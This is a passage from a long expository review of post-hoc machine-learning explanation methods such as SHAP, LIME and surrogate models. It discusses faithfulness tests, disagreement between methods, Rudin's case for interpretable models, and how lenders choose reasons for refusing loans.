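| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 70% |

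The first relation gives SHAP some support. Across all features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the effect of the shift was 0.63 for house prices and 0.29 for wine, compared with about zero for random attributions.

The last two relations are not fair tests of SHAP, because even exact SHAP values can violate them. In the running example, X1 has a SHAP value of 0 when it equals 1, yet raising it to 1.5 raises the output by 2.5. LIME is a local method, so it should suit these tests better. It had fewer violations of both relations on both datasets, although on the wine dataset its proportions were wrong 69 percent of the time, almost as often as SHAP's.

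Spieker and colleagues note that shifting one feature can produce unrealistic inputs and that the results are sensitive to the size of the shift. They treat a violation as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that the explanation is wrong.

### Tests with known answers

The most direct way to test an explanation is to use a model whose workings we know. The running example does this with a formula. For trained models, researchers often plant a pattern in the data and check whether the explanation identifies it. But the model may not have learned the pattern, as in the XOR experiment by Ayad and colleagues. Bastings and colleagues therefore plant a shortcut, such as a word that gives away the label, and first verify that the model uses it. A method that identifies such a shortcut may still miss subtler effects.

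Another approach is to intervene inside a model. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activity into many internal features, which are often easier to interpret. They then trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and used SHAP to explain the probes.

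To measure each feature's real effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched it off or strengthened it inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of the effect of strengthening it was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. The sign of the score did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. Yet SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well on the neural network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have found the real causes.

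That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are little evidence about SHAP's accuracy. SHAP was used to explain the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, so under Sarpong and Commey's rule this is a comparison between different targets. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so the weak correlation must have another cause. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word.

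The result for direction is even simpler to explain, because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged signed SHAP values over reviews. For a linear probe, that average is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in the explained reviews and its mean in the reference reviews. Both sets were random samples of the same data, so the sign of the difference is mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which do not have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP values for single sentences also avoid it, but for the linear probe, their correlation with the direction of the effect of switching off active features was only 0.14.

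Another experiment tested two kinds of edit, with 100 pairs of sentences for each. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79 percent of the time when the researchers added a clause that expressed a sentiment, but 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance, when they deleted the only sentiment word. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

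### Choosing a test

With so many tests giving different results, an analyst needs a reason to choose one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, propose a way to find one. Their November 2026 paper divides a faithfulness test into three choices: which inputs to compare, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form and sort them into three groups:

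- **Correspondence:** the attributions should predict how much the output changes.
- **Dependence:** changing the marked features should change the output. Comprehensiveness belongs here.
- **Retained support:** the marked features should be enough to keep the output, or changing the others should not matter. Sufficiency and insertion belong here.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests disagree because an explanation by itself is not a definite claim. A list of important features could mean that the features are necessary for the prediction or that they are enough to produce it. The analyst has to decide which claim matters, based on the kind of explanation, its purpose, and any rules that apply.

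The best way to test whether f uses a feature is to compare its outputs on inputs that differ only in that feature and take the largest change, because one real change is enough to show that it does. Most of the eight tests take an average, which instead measures how much the feature usually matters. Held-out fidelity is a better test of the claim that a surrogate can replace f on ordinary inputs, and X4's small separate effect is not evidence against that claim.

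The choice matters when a US lender refuses an application, because the law requires the lender to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, so that the explanation shows where the applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the researchers' example uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

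Shapley values also split joint effects, which can hide the most useful reason. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

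Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in the earlier one, where either a missed payment or a high debt triggers the same penalty. Changing only one would leave the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should rank joint effects, since the regulations do not settle it.

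## Should explanations computed after training be trusted at all?

The checks in the previous section take time, skill and access to the model. Some researchers conclude that models needing such checks should not make important decisions.

### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against trusting explanations computed after training in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched everything a black-box model computes, it would equal the model, and we could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. Rudin recommends interpretable models for decisions such as parole or medical treatment. These models are restricted to forms that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms.

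Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour, which is a surrogate. Rudin's argument works for surrogates but not for SHAP scores, which can't make predictions. In the running example, X1's score of 1.94 is exact but incomplete, because nobody could recover the formula of f from it.

Rudin also objects that an incomplete explanation can leave out what matters. For one photo of a dog, heat maps of the regions that influenced an image classifier looked almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps showed which regions the network used but not how it used them.

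Rudin argues that we can't trust a surrogate that agrees with its model 90 percent of the time, because it is wrong the other 10 percent. Anyone who can query the model can check whether the two agree on a given case, but it is harder to notice when a surrogate gives the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Access to COMPAS would have shown whether it depends on race, but its formula is a trade secret.

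Rudin argues that replacing a black box with an interpretable model does not usually reduce accuracy much when the data are a table of meaningful features. On records from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build and explain a black-box model of loan defaults. One entry was instead an interpretable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

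Other tasks are less favourable to readable models. In the bike-rental comparison described earlier, even the best readable surrogates were much less accurate than the neural network. For images, Rudin's collaborators built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and these were about as accurate as ordinary networks. But the comparison comes at the end of a deep network, so a person can see which parts were matched but not why.

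Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a readable decision tree. Leonelli proposes leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and using the language model to translate between text and the diagram. Leonelli describes that translation as an unsolved problem.

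These exceptions don't refute the policy Rudin suggests, which would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. That seems worth doing even if you trust SHAP, because people could then compare measured accuracy on that task instead of arguing about accuracy in general.

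Simple models are also less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that explaining a complex model can't provide. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. A three-rule model gives clerks far fewer chances to make one. But a new model can't explain an old decision. Someone denied parole last year needs to know about the model the court used then.

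### Can a partial explanation be useful?

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that explanations computed after training only approximate a model, but argue that they can still help doctors. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system highlighted regions of the X-ray than when it did not. With the highlighting, the radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

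If users make better decisions with highlighting, that is good evidence that the highlighting is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though they show nothing about how the classifier works.

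Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its input. Random punctuation couldn't help people do that, so the study is better evidence that explanations are faithful to the model. Other studies they cite found that explanations made people rely on a system too readily, or made the person and the system perform worse together.

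*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that interpretable models are simplifications too. This is true, but they simplify the world rather than another model. A three-rule model of reoffending can make wrong predictions, but a defendant can still see exactly how it reached its output. A surrogate for COMPAS can also be wrong about how COMPAS reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise the better objection that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers once treated a language network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes at a given step, as a built-in explanation. Later work cast doubt on whether those weights show what drives the output.

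### What do people do when methods disagree?

Post-hoc methods also often contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, ranked those features differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

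Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both position and sign. The last two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

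The comparison covered six attribution methods. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret without a comparison to chance. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71 percent of their features on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would be no better than chance. Rank agreement can be too strict. If two explanations rank features in the same order except that one adds an extra feature at the top, every shared feature is one place lower in that explanation, and the rank agreement is zero.

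In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons were that a method had a better theory or was newer (33 percent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 percent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). None of these reasons is evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. Intuition is an especially poor guide because explanations are most valuable when a model does something unexpected.

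Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. The paper's headline figure of 86 percent with no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may make a new model easier to explain, but it doesn't help with a model already in use, and agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right.

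*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents software that displays the rules inside a random forest beside its SHAP and LIME scores, so that experts can investigate disagreements. The three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble linking rules to scores. Some disagreements are expected, because the display counts how many rules mention a feature, not how many cases those rules affect.

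### Different methods, different questions

On a pluralist view, much of this disagreement is not a problem. Sarpong and Commey argue that "Which of these two attributions is correct?" is usually an ill-posed question, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct, even on a model simple enough for anyone to read. Suppose a lender's risk score rises by 3 points for each recent credit inquiry and by 1 point for each late payment. The average applicant has two inquiries and one late payment, and Maria has two inquiries and five late payments. The gradient, which is the slope of the score in each feature, ranks inquiries first, by 3 to 1. SHAP gives inquiries 0 and late payments 4. The gradient measures how much one more inquiry or late payment would change the score, while SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the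 difference between Maria's score and the average applicant's.

The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this account. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. In a linear model, the first pair gives the slope, and the second gives the slope times the feature's value if Integrated Gradients uses a reference input of zero. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if every method worked perfectly.

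But pluralism has limits. The question of whether f depends on a feature has one right answer, and a method that estimates its own target badly is wrong.

Users who don't know what a method measures might also reject a sound prediction. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of a refused loan. In one, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other, it counted against it. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. But if the applicant had never been bankrupt, both could be right. A bankruptcy would have raised the risk score, so the slope for bankruptcy points towards refusal. Not having one lowered the score compared with the average applicant, so the SHAP value points the other way.

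A company could also exploit the confusion by running several methods and publishing the most flattering result. Sullivan (2024) calls this "explanation hacking" in *SIDEs*. Stating the question the explanation is meant to answer before computing any scores would make this harder.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers set the wrong standard when they call an explanation method unfaithful because they found a counterexample, as many papers do. An explanation that is simpler than its model loses information, so there will always be counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

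They leave open how to measure this. One option for surrogates is fidelity on shuffled data, which, as shown earlier, limits how far the surrogate's global SHAP scores can be from those of f. But this measure is an average, so a surrogate could score well and still badly misdescribe the model for a small group of people. For decisions about individuals, it is more informative to measure fidelity separately in each region of inputs.

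A grade also depends on the test used to assign it. Jacovi and Goldberg list assumptions behind existing tests, one of which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But the earlier model, which converts a height in inches to centimetres and averages it with the centimetre column, gives the same outputs on real data as a model that uses only the centimetre column. If we compared outputs only on real data, marginal SHAP would fail this test because it correctly shows that the models use different columns.

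Some philosophers defend inaccurate explanations by comparing them to idealisations, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between gas particles, but it still explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related because those interactions hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan contrasts this law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms.

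Sullivan turns this idea into tests for explanations. In one, we remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model still makes the same decision. The linear surrogate in the running example fails because it leaves out X1, which produces most of the variation in f. The surrogate with curves leaves out only X4, and whether it passes depends on how we remove X4. The mean squared change in the output is about 20 times as large when we replace X4 with a random value as when we predict it from X3, as we saw when comparing LOCO and permutation importance. The surrogate with curves is therefore a good idealisation for someone interested in ordinary inputs, but not for an engineer worried about a broken sensor.

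Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP often risk failing as idealisations, partly because researchers have deliberately built models whose most important feature neither method detects. Sullivan also notes that physicists know where the gas law breaks down, but most people who receive an explanation of an AI decision don't know where it is inaccurate. An explanation can therefore pass every technical test and still mislead them, unless they also learn its purpose and limits.

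### From the model to the world

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) separate three claims that scientists often confuse. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. The third claim is that the model works the same way as the thing it predicts, which neither reliability nor faithfulness implies.

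DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and heat maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output much more than swapping random patches did, so the heat maps were faithful to the networks. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

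Testing a network at more hospitals exposes only the shortcuts that fail in at least one of them. If sick patients lay differently from healthy ones at every hospital, a network could rely on posture and pass every test. To detect this, researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way, and they would need medical knowledge to know what to vary.

Oh and Jin argue that the gap remains even when a model is right about every possible input, because two systems can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. This is a serious problem for claims about mechanisms but matters less for SHAP, which describes only how outputs depend on inputs. If a model correctly predicted the outcome of every possible change to its inputs, its marginal SHAP values would also be correct for the real process. Real models, such as the X-ray networks, fall far short of this.

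Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent did this. In simulations where the true effects were linear, SHAP and LIME often failed to recover even the direction of those effects.

Part of this failure comes from how people read SHAP values. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is β(x − μ), its coefficient times its distance from its mean, so a feature with a positive effect has a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average. Even with a perfect model, the SHAP value and the effect would have opposite signs in about half of all cases. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which recovers the coefficient in the linear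 case. They conclude that researchers can use SHAP and LIME to form hypotheses about the world but not to confirm them. Oh and Jin reach a similar conclusion and add that even a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model to be worth taking seriously.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

If a US lender's refusal notice lists "late payments" as a principal reason, the applicant could interpret this in several ways, each requiring different evidence.

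| What the applicant might conclude | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model used my late payments | The score changes when the lender changes only the late payments in my record |
| They lowered my score more than anything else did | Exact marginal SHAP values, with a stated reference profile |
| I would have been approved without them | The model approves my record with the late payments removed |
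| People who pay late default more often | Repayment records |
| Paying on time would make me less likely to default | Evidence about causes, such as an experiment |

The first three claims are about the model, and the lender can check them by running it. A sparse surrogate is weak evidence for any of them, because it may use a feature that the model ignores, as ProPublica's linear model may have done with race. Conditional SHAP is weak evidence too, because it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. The last two claims are about the world, and no explanation of the model can establish them.

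Even exact SHAP values don't determine the principal reason for a denial until the lender chooses a reference profile. Suppose a lender adds up points for each factor and approves applicants who score at least 60. The average applicant scores 90, and Daniel scores 50. Compared with the average, he loses 20 points for late payments, 15 for a short credit history and 5 for low income, so late payments are the principal reason. If the lender instead compares him with someone who scored exactly 60 and has the same payment record and income but a longer credit history, the whole 10-point difference comes from credit history. Credit history is then the principal reason, even though the model and Daniel's application are the same.

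Daniel may also want to challenge the decision. Leonelli objects that someone who disputes a SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model. That objection is fair when the notice is based on a surrogate or a poor estimate, but weaker if the lender reruns the actual model. If the late payments belong to someone else, the lender can delete them and see that Daniel's score rises above 60. But Daniel can't run the model, so he depends on the lender or a regulator to do it.

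Rudin's advice is attractive here because the FICO contest suggests that an additive model can predict defaults as well as a black box. A lender using an additive model could read each factor's points directly from it. The model would have no joint effects like the one between credit history and credit use in the previous section, so correcting a mistake in one factor would change the score by the same amount whatever the other factors were. The lender would still have to choose a reference profile and should identify it in the notice.
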